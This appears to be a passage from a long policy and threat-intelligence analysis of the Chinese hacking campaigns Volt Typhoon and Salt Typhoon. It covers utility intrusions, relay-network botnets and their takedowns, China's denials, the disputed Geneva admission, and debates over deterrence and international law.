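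The theft is also hard to notice. Dragos (2026) pointed out in slides for oil and gas companies that copying configurations looks like troubleshooting, because engineers also copy them when they look for a fault.

On this evidence, Dragos moved the group to Stage 2 of the scale for attacks on control systems devised by Assante and Robert Lee, who now runs Dragos. In 2024 Hanrahan had placed it in Stage 1. The higher stage suggests more than Dragos has shown, since Stage 2 originally involved building a weapon for a particular plant, and the company has reported none. Dragos describes unusually deep reconnaissance, with some manipulation of engineering software. Still, this is harder to explain as ordinary spying than anything known from Littleton. A foreign pipeline company might want to copy American settings, but it would have less reason to care what makes the process stop.

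### How much depends on Dragos

Dragos has a commercial interest in these findings, because utilities will want more monitoring if VOLTZITE looks more dangerous. The Littleton study is a sales document that ends with a link for requesting a demonstration. Dragos states in *Launched* (2026) that its annual review draws on its own monitoring network, investigations, consulting work and research, so outsiders can't check most of it. In the company's favor, its 2024 brief was more restrained than the agencies' advisory of the same month.

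Lawler's account and the FBI's visit confirm the Littleton intrusion independently of Dragos. The agencies separately reported the theft of control-system diagrams from a victim they did not name. Dragos is the only source for the February start date, the stolen grid maps and the list of critical customers. It is also the only source for the pipeline intrusions and the theft of configuration and alarm data, which are the strongest evidence in this section that the group is preparing to cause disruption.

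Congress heard a similar warning on December 2, 2025, from Zachary Tudor, who heads national security work at Idaho National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory known for control systems research. In *Testimony of Mr. Zachary Tudor*, his written evidence to a House energy subcommittee, Tudor (2025) said that Volt Typhoon had entered utility networks to position itself for disruption over the long term. He added that America's adversaries were already "mapping our infrastructure", and told the subcommittee that China was engaged in both espionage and pre-positioning.

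The testimony adds an expert's endorsement but little new evidence. It doesn't mention configuration files or alarm data, and its account of Volt Typhoon's intrusions relies largely on Microsoft's 2023 report, the agencies' advisory and Hanrahan's brief. Tudor cited these among the sources confirming that the Chinese campaigns "remain active", although the newest of the three was by then nearly two years old.

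## How the intruders came back after the 2024 takedown

On January 31, 2024, the day of the House hearing, the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had disabled the network of hijacked routers that hid Volt Typhoon's traffic. The operation cleaned the routers but not the networks of the power and water companies that the hackers had reached through them. The group was already building a replacement, which researchers first described in detail in October 2026.

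### How a relay network hides an intruder

A relay network is a chain of hijacked routers and other devices that hackers send traffic through to hide its origin. If a hacker in China logged in directly to a utility in Massachusetts, the utility's records would show a Chinese address, and a simple rule could block it. So the hacker connects to an entry point, often a rented server, and the traffic passes through several hijacked devices, the last of which is usually in the same region as the target. The utility's records show only this last device, which might be a home router in the next town, so the connection looks like an employee working from home.

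This layout is typical of the networks described in *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices*, an advisory that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published with agencies from nine other countries on April 23, 2026. Hackers use such networks at every stage of an intrusion, from scanning a target to copying out its data. Investigators who trace an intrusion back to the last device in the network find only another victim, whose owner has probably noticed nothing because the router still works.

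### The removal of the KV botnet

Volt Typhoon used the KV botnet, a set of hijacked devices under common control. Most were Cisco and NetGear routers so old that their makers no longer issued security updates. In December 2023, with a court's permission, the FBI deleted the malware from hundreds of these routers in the United States and blocked their contact with the devices that controlled them. The protection was temporary, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking*. Restarting a router undid the FBI's changes and left it open to reinfection, so the department urged owners to replace the outdated routers.

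A judge signed the first warrant on December 6, and the hackers noticed the takedown almost at once. Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the US telecommunications company Lumen, tracked their response through traffic crossing Lumen's network. According to its report *KV-botnet*, the hackers spent eight straight hours on December 8 trying to reinfect devices, and about ten more the next day. They contacted 3,045 devices, including about a third of the NetGear ProSAFE firewalls on the internet, and seem to have regained roughly a fifth of those they contacted. Lumen then blocked traffic to their control servers. By the end of January, Black Lotus Labs had seen no new servers and judged that the main part of the botnet was inert.

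The takedown closed one route to the victims, as intended. But a hacker with a utility's passwords can use them from any other address. At Littleton, removing the intruders from a single network required rebuilding it completely.

### The part that survived

The KV botnet had a second part, called JDY, which searched the internet for vulnerable equipment. It shrank from about 1,500 devices to about 650 by mid-January 2024 but kept running. Black Lotus Labs' *Expanded JDY IoT and SOHO botnet enables rapid vulnerability exploitation* reports that it had more than 1,500 again by June 2026, which is about its size before the FBI acted. Uren (2026), in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, repeats Lumen's point that JDY has more than doubled in size since the takedown, but that is true only against the low point of January 2024. The range of devices has changed more than the number.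 JDY used to consist of two models of Cisco router and now includes equipment from at least seven manufacturers, so no single fix would remove it.

JDY's control server sends each hijacked device a list of addresses to probe. The device records what software answers at each one and reports back. When a flaw in a product becomes public, hackers with these results can look up who runs it and break in before the owners install the fix. The hackers entered Littleton through a Fortinet firewall, and Black Lotus Labs saw JDY step up its scans of Fortinet equipment immediately after a new flaw was disclosed. Most of the addresses JDY scanned belonged to the US military and associated entities.

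JDY probably serves several Chinese groups, so a utility that detects one of its scans can't conclude that Volt Typhoon is interested in it. An early report of the group's return should be read with similar caution. In November 2024 the security company SecurityScorecard announced that Volt Typhoon was exploiting old routers again and had compromised 30% of the visible Cisco RV320 and RV325 models in 37 days, according to ITPro's *The infamous Volt Typhoon hacker group is back*. JDY was built from the same two models, so SecurityScorecard may have seen a scanner that had never gone away rather than a new route into victims' networks.

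### Networks that several groups share

The allied agencies wrote in April 2026 that most hackers linked to China probably now use relay networks, and that a single network could serve more than one group. They also cited evidence that Chinese information security companies build and run these networks. One such company, Integrity Technology Group, managed Raptor Train, a network that infected more than 200,000 devices in 2024. When the FBI dismantled it that September, someone tried and failed to stop the operation by flooding the bureau's servers with traffic, according to the Justice Department's *Court-authorized operation disrupts worldwide botnet*.

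The agencies wrote that Volt Typhoon had used relay networks for pre-positioning, while another group, Flax Typhoon, had used a different one for espionage. Using a relay network therefore shows that an intruder wants to stay hidden, but not whether it intends to spy or sabotage. Sharing these networks also makes intruders harder to identify. Investigators used to recognize a group partly by its IP addresses, but now two groups may use the same address, and each changes addresses constantly.

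In late August 2026 the United States acted against another supplier, known as QTFY after the initials its hackers use. The FBI's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), written with the NSA and the Cyber National Mission Force, attributes QTFY to a company founded in Nanjing in 2018. One of its platforms, QScan, looked for weaknesses in other people's systems and exploited them. It processed more than two million tasks on a single day in 2024. Another platform, QTRouter, hid its users' traffic, partly by mixing it with traffic from ordinary customers of commercial proxy services. The US government seized internet domains that QTFY had hard-coded into both platforms. The platforms needed those domains to communicate and check logins, so the seizure made both inoperable, as The Record's *QScan and QTRouter takedown* explains.

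There is no public evidence that Volt Typhoon lost anything in the August seizures, although QTFY went after some of the same kinds of target. QTFY planted remote-access malware on energy systems in Taiwan in 2021, scanned US power and telecommunications companies in May 2024, and targeted a US water district in February 2026. But the FBI does not list Volt Typhoon among the company's business partners. The partners it lists include two units of China's Ministry of State Security, one of which had also dealt with a company associated with Salt Typhoon, a different group. Black Lotus Labs had tracked QTFY's system for a year and described its owner as a "quartermaster" that supplied various Chinese hackers, but did not name Volt Typhoon as a customer.

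Even successful takedowns have come late. Uren notes that the KV botnet had been active for nearly two years when the FBI disrupted it, and that Raptor Train had been active for more than four years.

### Silent Train

Black Lotus Labs' *Silent Train*, published on October 28, 2026, describes the system Volt Typhoon used instead. The researchers first saw steady activity in November 2023, weeks before the FBI's operation, and it increased afterward. Because the group already had this system running when it lost the first one, it did not have to recover from the takedown.

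The hackers build Silent Train from devices they take over as needed, rather than from a fixed set. They link the devices into a chain, use it to enter one target, then clean up and discard it. They build a new chain even to revisit the same victim, according to Zetter (2026), in *Silent Train*. They can rebuild a chain from different devices in less than two minutes, and their sessions last about four hours on average. They have exploited more than 27 classes of device and keep particular types for particular positions in the chain. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) attributes these figures to the lead researcher, Michael Horka, and his team. The FBI could clean the KV botnet because it could find hundreds of routers carrying the same malware. It has far less to find when a chain lasts only hours, and Horka said that "there isn't one network to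 take down".

The group also changed how it broke in. It targeted the central systems that administrators use to manage many computers or network links at once, often entering through zero-days, flaws that the product's maker doesn't yet know about. Black Lotus Labs counts one likely zero-day and four confirmed ones, in Versa Director, N-able N-central, Cisco Catalyst SD-WAN and VeloCloud Orchestrator. *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network* (Zorz, 2026) lists the flaw used in each product. Some of the victims were IT companies that manage networks for others, so one break-in could give the group access to many customers' networks.

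An intruder who controls such a system can skip most of the steps in the agencies' 2024 account, including lateral movement, and leaves fewer traces. Investigators found code that existed only in the computers' memory, and in several cases the intruders had altered or erased the logs. Some visits lasted only minutes. A defender who followed the May 2023 hunting guide would look for suspicious commands on Windows computers and could miss this kind of intrusion.

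On the same day, Cisco's security arm, Talos, described a group it calls UAT-11473, which used the same Cisco flaw to install malware named KeyDrift. The malware maintains access to network controllers and steals encryption keys. The group's infrastructure "overlaps considerably" with Silent Train, but Talos tracks the group under a separate name. Chinese groups share infrastructure, so the overlap isn't enough to attribute KeyDrift to Volt Typhoon.

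#### Hundreds of victims

Over three years, Black Lotus Labs notified hundreds of victims. They included telecommunications companies, government bodies, defense contractors, satellite operators and universities with military ties, as well as organizations in water, energy, rail, shipping, aviation and emergency services. Unnamed sources said the hacking had also affected Energy Department facilities and utilities, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*.

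The total presumably includes victims that have since removed the intruders. It must also omit others, because the researchers could report only what they observed, and Horka warned against treating their observations as a "complete census". Black Lotus Labs has not said how many of the victims were utilities.

The list of victims also complicates the official account of the group's purpose. The targets were concentrated in Hawaii, California and Texas, which have major military bases and the communications and supply networks that support US operations in the Pacific. The researchers take this as a sign of preparation for a crisis there. But a spy tracking US forces in the Pacific would choose the same places, and defense contractors are ordinary targets for espionage. Horka told Zetter that the hackers had copied passwords as well as documents on military operations and network structures,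 and that the aim was "a combination of the two", espionage and preparation for a crisis. His account is hard to reconcile with Coker's testimony that espionage was not the focus, but it fits the thefts that Dragos attributes to VOLTZITE.

### Were the intruders evicted?

In July 2025 Kristina Walter, a senior NSA official, said publicly that Volt Typhoon had wanted to stay quietly in American networks for a long time and had failed. But in 2026 Dragos said the group was still inside some US utilities.

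The NSA collects intelligence abroad, so it might learn from the hackers' own communications that they had lost access. It does not monitor networks inside private utilities, so it relies on reports from their owners, the FBI and security companies. Dragos has sensors in its customers' control networks and investigates intrusions there, but it can say little about a utility that never hired it. Both also have an interest in their answer, since the NSA had spent two years helping to hunt the group and Dragos sells the means of finding it. Neither could have checked more than a fraction of the country's roughly 50,000 water systems, most of which serve fewer than 10,000 people.

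The Silent Train findings count against the broadest reading of the NSA's claim, that the campaign was over. The flaws in N-able's and Cisco's products became public in August 2025 and February 2026, so when Walter spoke, no victim could have installed a fix and at least two of the group's ways in were still open. The claim may still be correct in a narrower sense, if hunters removed the footholds they knew about while the hackers kept others or gained new ones. The findings make Dragos's view more plausible but don't confirm it, because nobody has published a list of utilities where the hackers still have access.

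The dispute is hard to settle because a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that nothing is there. As an invented example, suppose a utility thinks there is a 20% chance that it has an intruder, and it runs a search that would catch 30% of intruders. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 15%. A search that would catch 90% would bring it down to between 2% and 3%. Deleted logs, stolen passwords and four-hour visits all make a real search more likely to miss an intruder. Littleton, for example, had an intruder for about nine months and found out from a phone call.

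Confirming an eviction also doesn't establish why the intruders were there. A spy who loses access to a telephone company will try to get it back, and so will a military planner who loses access to a pumping station. The operators' two days of frantic work in December 2023 showed that they valued the KV botnet, but a spy or a military planner would have valued it. Eviction also prevents investigators from seeing what the intruder would have done next, which is why federal officials asked Littleton to delay its fix. Waiting may help investigators learn more about the intruder's purpose, but it risks letting the intruder act before the fix is made.

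## What Beijing said, and the dispute over the purpose

The Chinese government denies any part in Volt Typhoon. But at a closed meeting in Geneva in December 2024, a Chinese diplomat linked the intrusions to US support for Taiwan, and most of the Americans present took the remarks as an admission. No one on the Chinese side is known to have come closer to explaining the intrusions.

### The public denials

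China made its case in three reports from its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center (CVERC), published in April, July and October 2024. The Foreign Ministry endorsed each one. The day the first was published, ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that Volt Typhoon was a ransomware gang, criminals who lock a victim's files and demand payment, and was "not sponsored by any state or region" (Xinhua, 2024).

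The first report, *Volt Typhoon* (2024), comes closest to a technical test. CVERC searched VirusTotal, Google's service for checking suspicious files, for the 29 files that Microsoft and the allied agencies had listed in May 2023 as traces of the hackers. It found 13, which VirusTotal associated with five internet addresses. All five also appeared in a report by ThreatMon, a US security company, on a ransomware gang called Dark Power, although a picture on the back cover hid the list. CVERC concluded that Volt Typhoon was more likely a criminal group and that Microsoft and the agencies had blamed China too hastily.

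Shared addresses are weak evidence that files have the same author. Services such as VirusTotal run a file on a test computer and record the addresses it contacts, which can include some that Windows contacts by itself. One of CVERC's five addresses came up for all 13 files, which could mean that it came from the test computers rather than the hackers. Gökhan Yüceler, ThreatMon's technology chief, denied that the company's research showed any connection between the two groups, according to The Record's *Chinese cyber agency accused of 'false and baseless' claims*. Yüceler said ThreatMon had removed the addresses from its report because they might be wrong. Trellix, another company whose work CVERC cited, also rejected the connection.

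The dates don't fit well either. ThreatMon first observed Dark Power in January 2023, but Microsoft traced Volt Typhoon's campaign to mid-2021, and the agencies later found signs of access going back at least five years. CVERC simply inferred that the gang must have been active earlier. The gang's behavior is even harder to reconcile with Volt Typhoon's. Dark Power attacked at least ten organizations in March 2023, left ransom notes and threatened to publish stolen data. A ransomware gang would earn nothing by staying hidden in a water utility's network for years.

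CVERC was right that Microsoft and the agencies had not published their grounds for attributing the hacking to China, so outsiders can't fully check the attribution. But the lists of files were meant to help defenders find the intruders, so CVERC couldn't refute the attribution by testing them.

Much of the first report is about money. CVERC noted that the House hearing took place five days before the deadline for the president's budget, that the administration then requested $103 million more for CISA, and that Lumen had won a $110 million defense contract about a month before it reported on the KV botnet. According to China Daily (2024), the second report alleged another motive, the renewal of Section 702. Wray did praise that surveillance law at the hearing. But officials would also ask for money and legal powers if the intruder were real, so these requests don't help show whether it was.

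In the second report, CVERC also cited an anonymous source at ThreatMon who supposedly said that intelligence agencies had manipulated the company. Yüceler called this "entirely false and baseless". The Record's *Beijing accused of misusing Western research* explains that CVERC also misread the security company Mandiant. Mandiant had written that it had not seen Volt Typhoon break into one type of remote-access device. CVERC presented this as contradicting CISA's warning that the group was exploiting such devices, but CISA could have seen intrusions that Mandiant had not.

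By October the accusation had changed. CVERC's *Volt Typhoon III* (2024) called the affair a false-flag operation, one staged to look like somebody else's work. The report relied heavily on Marble, a US toolkit that disguises who wrote a piece of malware and can insert text in Chinese, Russian, Korean, Persian or Arabic. Marble would matter if the case against China depended on Chinese words in malicious code, but Volt Typhoon mostly lived off the land, using tools already on its victims' systems, which left little code to plant words in.

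The third report also describes US surveillance at length, using what it presents as internal NSA documents. According to CVERC, the NSA had installed more than 50,000 pieces of spyware worldwide, and used the word "pre-position" for planting back doors in network equipment on its way to customers. The United States does spy on a very large scale, but that isn't evidence of who broke into Littleton's firewall. A false flag would have required US agencies to spend years inside American utilities while deceiving or recruiting their own allies and several competing security companies, and CVERC offered no evidence that they had done so.

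The ransomware theory, which blames criminals for the intrusions, also conflicts with the false-flag theory, which blames the US government. China's Foreign Ministry used both in *Spokesperson's Remarks on Report Revealing Truths of US Hyping* (2024), in which Mao Ning repeated that Volt Typhoon was a ransomware group and then accused the United States of using technical methods to frame other countries. The ministry was still rejecting US hacking charges in August 2026, when Lin said the American statement on QTFY lacked evidence, according to the state-run Global Times article *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026).

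### The Geneva meeting

The Wall Street Journal revealed the meeting in *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* (April 2025). Nate Fick, the Biden administration's ambassador for cyberspace, led the half-day session, which about a dozen US and Chinese representatives attended. The Americans said China did not seem to understand how dangerous it was to pre-position in civilian infrastructure, or how far the United States would see this as an act of war. They also wanted to convey their doubts that President Xi Jinping and other leaders fully knew what the hackers were doing. Wang Lei, a senior cyber official at the Foreign Ministry, then indicated that the intrusions resulted from US military backing for Taiwan, according to current and former US officials.

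Wang's exact words are not public. A former US official described the remarks as "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", and neither Wang nor any colleague said directly that China was responsible. But most of the US delegation interpreted the remarks as a tacit admission and a warning to stay out of a conflict over Taiwan. All of this comes from people the newspaper did not name. Some of the ambiguity disappeared as the story spread. Schneier (2025) kept it in the title *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*, but Paganini (2025) used the title *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure*.

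One reason for caution is that Wang had already publicly linked Volt Typhoon to Taiwan while denying that China was involved. In an April 2024 television interview published by China's Foreign Ministry (2024), Wang complained that the United States had for the first time linked cybersecurity to Taiwan when "cooking up" Volt Typhoon, and added that any attempt to gain an advantage in future scenarios over Taiwan would be futile. If Wang made the same complaint less directly in Geneva, the Americans could have mistaken it for an explanation of China's motives.

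However, Wang probably did say something new, because the Americans were used to the standard denial and what they heard in Geneva startled them. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, told the Journal that a Chinese official would acknowledge the hacking only on instructions from the top of Xi's government. That is a reason to take any admission seriously, but it isn't evidence that Wang made one.

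In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on U.S. Media's Distorted and False Report* (2025), China's Foreign Ministry called the story "complete disinformation". In the same answer, Lin said that any US attempt to use Taiwan to contain China was doomed to fail, objected to US-Taiwan military cooperation on cyber matters, and urged Washington to avoid "miscalculation". The denial therefore included much of the warning that the Americans said they had heard, but not the admission.

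Even if Wang did admit the hacking, the remarks are better evidence of how China wanted to use the access in late 2024 than of why the hackers first sought it. US agencies had exposed the campaign by then, so China revealed little by hinting at it.

### Four purposes the access could serve

US officials and outside analysts have suggested that China wants the access to slow US mobilization, break the public's will to fight, deter the United States from intervening, or give its leaders options without a fixed plan for using it. China could want all four, but each purpose would lead its hackers to choose somewhat different victims and behave differently.

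#### Slowing US mobilization

Matthew Ferren, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who coauthored the 2023 US cybersecurity strategy, takes the military view. He writes in *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China's Threat* that China's pre-positioning prepares for wartime missions to disrupt US command and control and delay the deployment of forces. A planner with this aim would want access to ports, railways, communications links and the utilities around military bases, and would hide it, because the Americans would close any access they found. The victims in Guam fit this purpose well, as do the many targets that Black Lotus Labs found in Hawaii, California and Texas. Littleton does not fit it well, because it is not a major supplier to any base.

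#### Breaking public will

The Littleton intrusion makes more sense if the aim is to frighten civilians in many ordinary towns at once. The intrusion into the mapping network of a large city's emergency services also fits, since a slower recovery would make an outage more frightening. It is much less clear that the plan would work, because people who lose their water to a foreign attack may become more willing to fight. Easterly's example, the Colonial Pipeline shutdown, doesn't settle this, because the attackers were criminals and there was no war for Americans to turn against.

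Hackers would need the same secrecy for either of these purposes, so only their choice of victims could show which one they had. Most victims are unnamed, and the known cases include some that fit each purpose.

#### Deterring intervention

Deterrence requires the opponent to know about the danger, but Volt Typhoon worked hard to stay hidden and the Chinese government denied everything. The main evidence for deterrence is Wang's remarks in Geneva, which came long after the hacking began. Of the four proposed purposes, deterrence is therefore the least convincing as the original one, though China may have adopted it after the United States exposed the campaign.

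#### Keeping options open

Cary thinks Volt Typhoon probably belongs to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, and describes the access as an option the military prepares for political leaders. In *Can Chinese Cyber Operations Be Deterred, with Dakota Cary* (Lostri, Cary and Patja, 2024), a podcast recorded before the Geneva meeting, he compares it to building missiles, which a military does without planning to fire them at once. The hackers' organization has its own reason to collect as many such options as it can. This would explain why the victims are so varied, why the hackers kept their access for years, and why nobody has published any destructive code.

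This explanation fits almost any set of victims, so the evidence could hardly count against it. Cary also warns against seeing strategy in every delay. Analysts tend to call intruders patient when they return to a network months later, but paperwork in another department may have caused the delay. Either a careful plan or a wait for approval could explain why the hackers who copied a utility's data came back months later.

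The evidence best supports a combination of these purposes. The hackers' orders were probably to gain and keep broad access, which military planners could then use against mobilization, public morale or both. Dragos found that the group studied what makes a pipeline shut down, which strengthens the case that the access was meant for disruption but doesn't show which purpose the disruption would serve.

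### Can secret access deter?

The political scientist Fiona Cunningham traces China's interest in this kind of threat to 1999, when the United States mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. China then turned to cyberattacks and other "information-age weapons" to make up for its weaker conventional forces, Cunningham writes in *Strategic Substitution*. The aim was coercive leverage, which Cunningham defined in an interview with The Wire China as the ability to threaten an adversary with pain, risk or damage. In a talk at UCLA, Cunningham said that China wanted leverage that was credible and quick to acquire. Threatening to use nuclear weapons first was less credible, and building forces that could win a conventional war was slower. Part of the leverage comes from the risk that a conflict escalates to nuclear war.

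On this theory, access to American utilities could be valuable even if China never used it. The Diplomat's *In a Crisis, Could China Coerce Taiwan Through Cyberspace?* (2024) argues that tensions over Taiwan are more likely to produce coercive crises than outright war. In such a crisis, China might gain more by threatening to cut off power than by actually cutting it off.

The United States can be deterred only by a threat it knows about, but it will remove any foothold it knows about. *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* (Hurel and Mott, 2025), a Microsoft-funded paper for the British defense institute RUSI, contrasts cyber capabilities with nuclear weapons. A state can display a missile and still use it later, whereas a cyber capability may become useless once the victim fixes the flaw it depends on. The paper cites capability, credibility and communication as requirements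 for deterrence, but with a foothold, communicating the threat can destroy the capability.

China can partly avoid this problem by never revealing a particular foothold. When US investigators find hackers in some utilities, they suspect that others are affected too. Easterly warned Congress that there were probably many more, which conveyed the danger without China having to. The group's return after the 2024 takedown reinforced that warning. The Americans understood Geneva as a private hint paired with a public denial, a combination that lets China issue a warning without accepting responsibility.

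Credibility is harder to achieve, because the United States may believe that Chinese hackers can cut the power in some places without believing that China would order it. Cary urges US policymakers to work out when in a crisis China would decide to attack civilian infrastructure, because the right response depends on whether that decision would come before or after fighting starts.

The threat also has to be conditional. It gives Washington a reason to stay out of a war over Taiwan only if Washington believes that staying out would prevent an attack on US infrastructure. If Washington expected an attack either way, it would gain nothing by holding back and might even act sooner. Wang's ambiguous remarks did little to make that condition clear.

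Secret access can deter, mainly because the victim has discovered some of it and fears there is more. There is no public evidence that Volt Typhoon's access has made the United States less willing to defend Taiwan. By the time the Journal reported the meeting, senior Trump administration officials were saying that the Pentagon would carry out more cyber strikes against China.

### Proposals around the Trump–Xi summit

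The United States has to find a way to deter China from keeping its footholds, and the debate over how to do so intensified in 2026. In March the Trump administration published a cyber strategy that promised consequences for attackers, and in May Trump went to Beijing to meet Xi.

*Cyber Redlines and China* (Vish, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, urged Trump to draw a red line at the summit. Under this proposal, the United States would no longer tolerate access to systems that have no espionage value and could only be useful for harming civilians. Washington would not have to prove harmful intent, because "mere presence is enough". The commentary recommended that, if the hackers stayed, Washington impose proportional penalties that are easy to switch on and off, such as stricter enforcement of the 2022 law against imports made with Uyghur forced labor, or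 more effort to intercept sanctioned oil on its way to China.

Vish also gave an example of how such threats fail. In 2021 President Biden warned Russia that the United States would act if it kept sheltering ransomware gangs. When Russia invaded Ukraine the next year, the United States directed its penalties at the war instead, and by 2023 ransomware attacks on US infrastructure had increased again.

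Under Vish's red line, the United States would not have to establish why an intruder was in a water plant. But the line works only for systems that have a single plausible use to an intruder. Telephone companies and the IT firms that manage other organizations' networks also have espionage value, so an intruder could stay in them without crossing the line.

Ferren, writing before the administration published its strategy, doubted that threats would work at all. China considers pre-positioning essential preparation for war, and US red lines against it have not held, nor did the one drawn in 2015 against the theft of intellectual property. Ferren thinks that only consequences outside cyberspace, such as sanctions, export controls or limits on market access, could change China's behavior. He sees little sign that US leaders would impose them. Vish also favors economic penalties and recognizes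 that they compete with other priorities, so the two disagree mostly about whether a US government would impose them.

Ferren would put the effort into defense, because Chinese planners who doubt that cyberattacks would paralyze US forces have less reason to gamble on seizing Taiwan quickly. Cary thinks this could work for military bases, which have money and a duty to keep operating. The military is trying to buy small nuclear reactors so that bases don't depend on local power companies. But over the next decade, he does not expect small utilities to be able to keep out a military with tens of thousands of people working on the problem. If both are right, better defenses would protect mobilization long before they protected towns like Littleton, and frightening civilians would become the more promising use of the access.

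### Footholds and international law

In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts agreed on a peacetime norm. Under it, states should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that violates their obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its service to the public. Vish notes that all UN members, including China, have repeatedly affirmed this norm. It is voluntary, so a state that breaks it faces political criticism but no automatic legal consequence.

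The intruders at Littleton are not known to have damaged anything or interrupted anyone's supply. The norm is about damage and impairment, so read literally it doesn't cover them. A broader reading would include preparation, on the grounds that the norm offers little protection if a state may get everything ready for an attack. Vish moves toward the broader reading, calling it inherently destabilizing to hold infrastructure at risk in peacetime and arguing that the United States would never accept Chinese military units physically preparing to sabotage a power station.

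The comparison is politically powerful, but its legal basis is uncertain. Foreign soldiers hiding in a substation would plainly violate a country's territorial sovereignty, but governments disagree about whether logging in to that country's computers from abroad does too. France has said that unauthorized entry into its systems may violate its sovereignty, while Britain has said that sovereignty alone provides no specific rule against such entry. International law also has no general ban on espionage, so the legal case depends partly on showing that a foothold was not kept for spying.

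The UN Charter is binding and prohibits both the use of force and the threat of it. A foothold is hard to call a use of force if it has damaged nothing, and hard to call a threat while it remains secret, because nobody has received a threat. The legal case against China would be stronger if it openly used its access to warn the United States away from Taiwan. An ambiguous hint in a private meeting may convey some of that warning while providing very little evidence of a threat.

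Hurel and Mott write that no cyberattack has yet amounted to a use of force, and that states do not agree on what would. They want governments to work out when crossing a red line would count as a threat or use of force. Because governments have not agreed on a legal threshold, the American statement in Geneva about an act of war was a political warning.

China denies having any footholds, so it has not defended them as lawful. Feng reported that in August 2026 Lin accused the NSA of pre-positioning in China's National Time Service Center and called such conduct dangerous. The United States condemns Volt Typhoon, although it prepared similar access in Iran under Nitro Zeus. Customary international law forms from what states consistently do and accept as law, but states' conduct on footholds contradicts their statements.

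## Salt Typhoon, a similar intrusion that was read as espionage

An intrusion that looks like spying usually draws a milder response than one that looks like preparation for war. Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state group that broke into American telephone and internet companies, shows how officials tell the two apart. Like Volt Typhoon, it had deep access to a service the whole country depends on, but US officials called the campaign espionage when it became public in 2024.

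### What the hackers reached and what they took

Anne Neuberger, President Biden's deputy national security adviser for cyber, said in a briefing published by the White House (2024) that the government had counted nine compromised US carriers by late December 2024. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) lists Verizon, AT&T and Lumen among them. Investigators found the ninth victim after the government sent carriers a guide to the hackers' techniques, so the count partly depended on who had looked for intrusions.

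At one carrier, a single administrator account had access to more than 100,000 routers, the devices that direct traffic through a network. Neuberger believed that such broad access let the hackers locate millions of people and record phone calls at will. They seem to have used only part of this ability. They collected locations and call records for a large number of people, many of them around Washington, but Neuberger estimated that they took the content of calls and texts from probably fewer than 100.

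The hackers also reached the systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. In *Communications Networks Safety and Security*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, James Lewis pointed out that wiretap orders would show China which of its agents the United States had detected. Neuberger said that the hackers had erased logs and that many carriers had not kept adequate ones, so investigators would probably never learn the full scope of the intrusion.

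### Why officials called it espionage

Neuberger said the hackers located phones around the capital, tried to find out who owned them, and then listened to the ones that belonged to "government targets of interest". According to Insurance Journal (2024), the FBI said that most of the people targeted were "primarily involved in government or political activity". Gallagher names Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, as one of them.

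The intruders' interest in who owned particular phones is strong evidence of spying. Someone planning to shut down a phone network has to know how its equipment fits together, but has little reason to care who owns a particular phone.

Agencies from 13 countries reached the same conclusion in an August 2025 joint advisory, the NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), which covers intrusions that partly overlap with Salt Typhoon. The agencies wrote that data stolen from telecommunications, hotel and transport companies could let Chinese intelligence track its targets' communications and movements around the world. They linked the intrusions to at least three Chinese companies that supply the country's intelligence services, including units of the military and the Ministry of State Security.

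Officials could judge the purpose of Salt Typhoon more easily than that of Volt Typhoon, because the Salt Typhoon hackers had already spied and officials didn't have to infer a purpose from unused access. But evidence of spying doesn't rule out other aims.

### Lonergan and Poznansky's argument for two responses

US politicians of both parties have tended to treat the two campaigns as one problem that deterring China would solve. Lonergan and Poznansky argue that this is a mistake because the campaigns differ in objective and timing.

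They doubt that threats can stop espionage. China has already taken the information from the carriers, so there is nothing left to deter there. Such intelligence is so valuable to China that the United States could hardly threaten a penalty large enough to deter future theft without risking escalation. The United States also spies in the same way. After China stole the records of millions of federal employees from the Office of Personnel Management, James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, said in 2015, "You have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did."

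Lonergan and Poznansky would therefore treat Salt Typhoon as a counterintelligence problem. They want the government and carriers to find the full extent of the intrusion, remove the hackers, replace weak equipment and work out whom Chinese intelligence will target next. They see some use in hacking operations to degrade China's ability to spy, but warn that the United States should then expect similar operations against its own espionage.

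The most serious harm from Volt Typhoon hasn't happened yet and could still be deterred. China is unlikely to use its access outside a crisis or war, so the first task is to deter war. If that fails, Lonergan and Poznansky expect threats to do little to protect military targets, since China would already be fighting US forces and would use everything it had to slow them. Those targets need backups instead. Attacks on civilians may be easier to deter. Chinese leaders might fear that blackouts would rally Americans behind the war, or the United States might threaten something those leaders value, such as their control over information entering China. Such a threat would have to be credible and known to China beforehand, which is difficult with cyber capabilities.

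The argument works better for diplomacy than for repairs. A carrier and a water company both have to find the intruders, remove them and segment the network, whatever the intruders wanted. Whether they were spying or preparing an attack matters most when a government decides what to say to Beijing. Washington's threats lose credibility if it threatens retaliation over ordinary spying. But if it treats preparation for an attack as ordinary spying, China may conclude that it can continue.

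### Could the same access cut or redirect traffic?

A spy can work in a utility's office network without touching the systems that run its pumps, so Volt Typhoon's search for operational technology (OT) helped US agencies recognize pre-positioning. An intrusion at a telecom carrier doesn't provide that clue, because a spy collects traffic from the same routers that deliver the service. Anyone who can change a router's settings to copy traffic can usually also redirect or block it.

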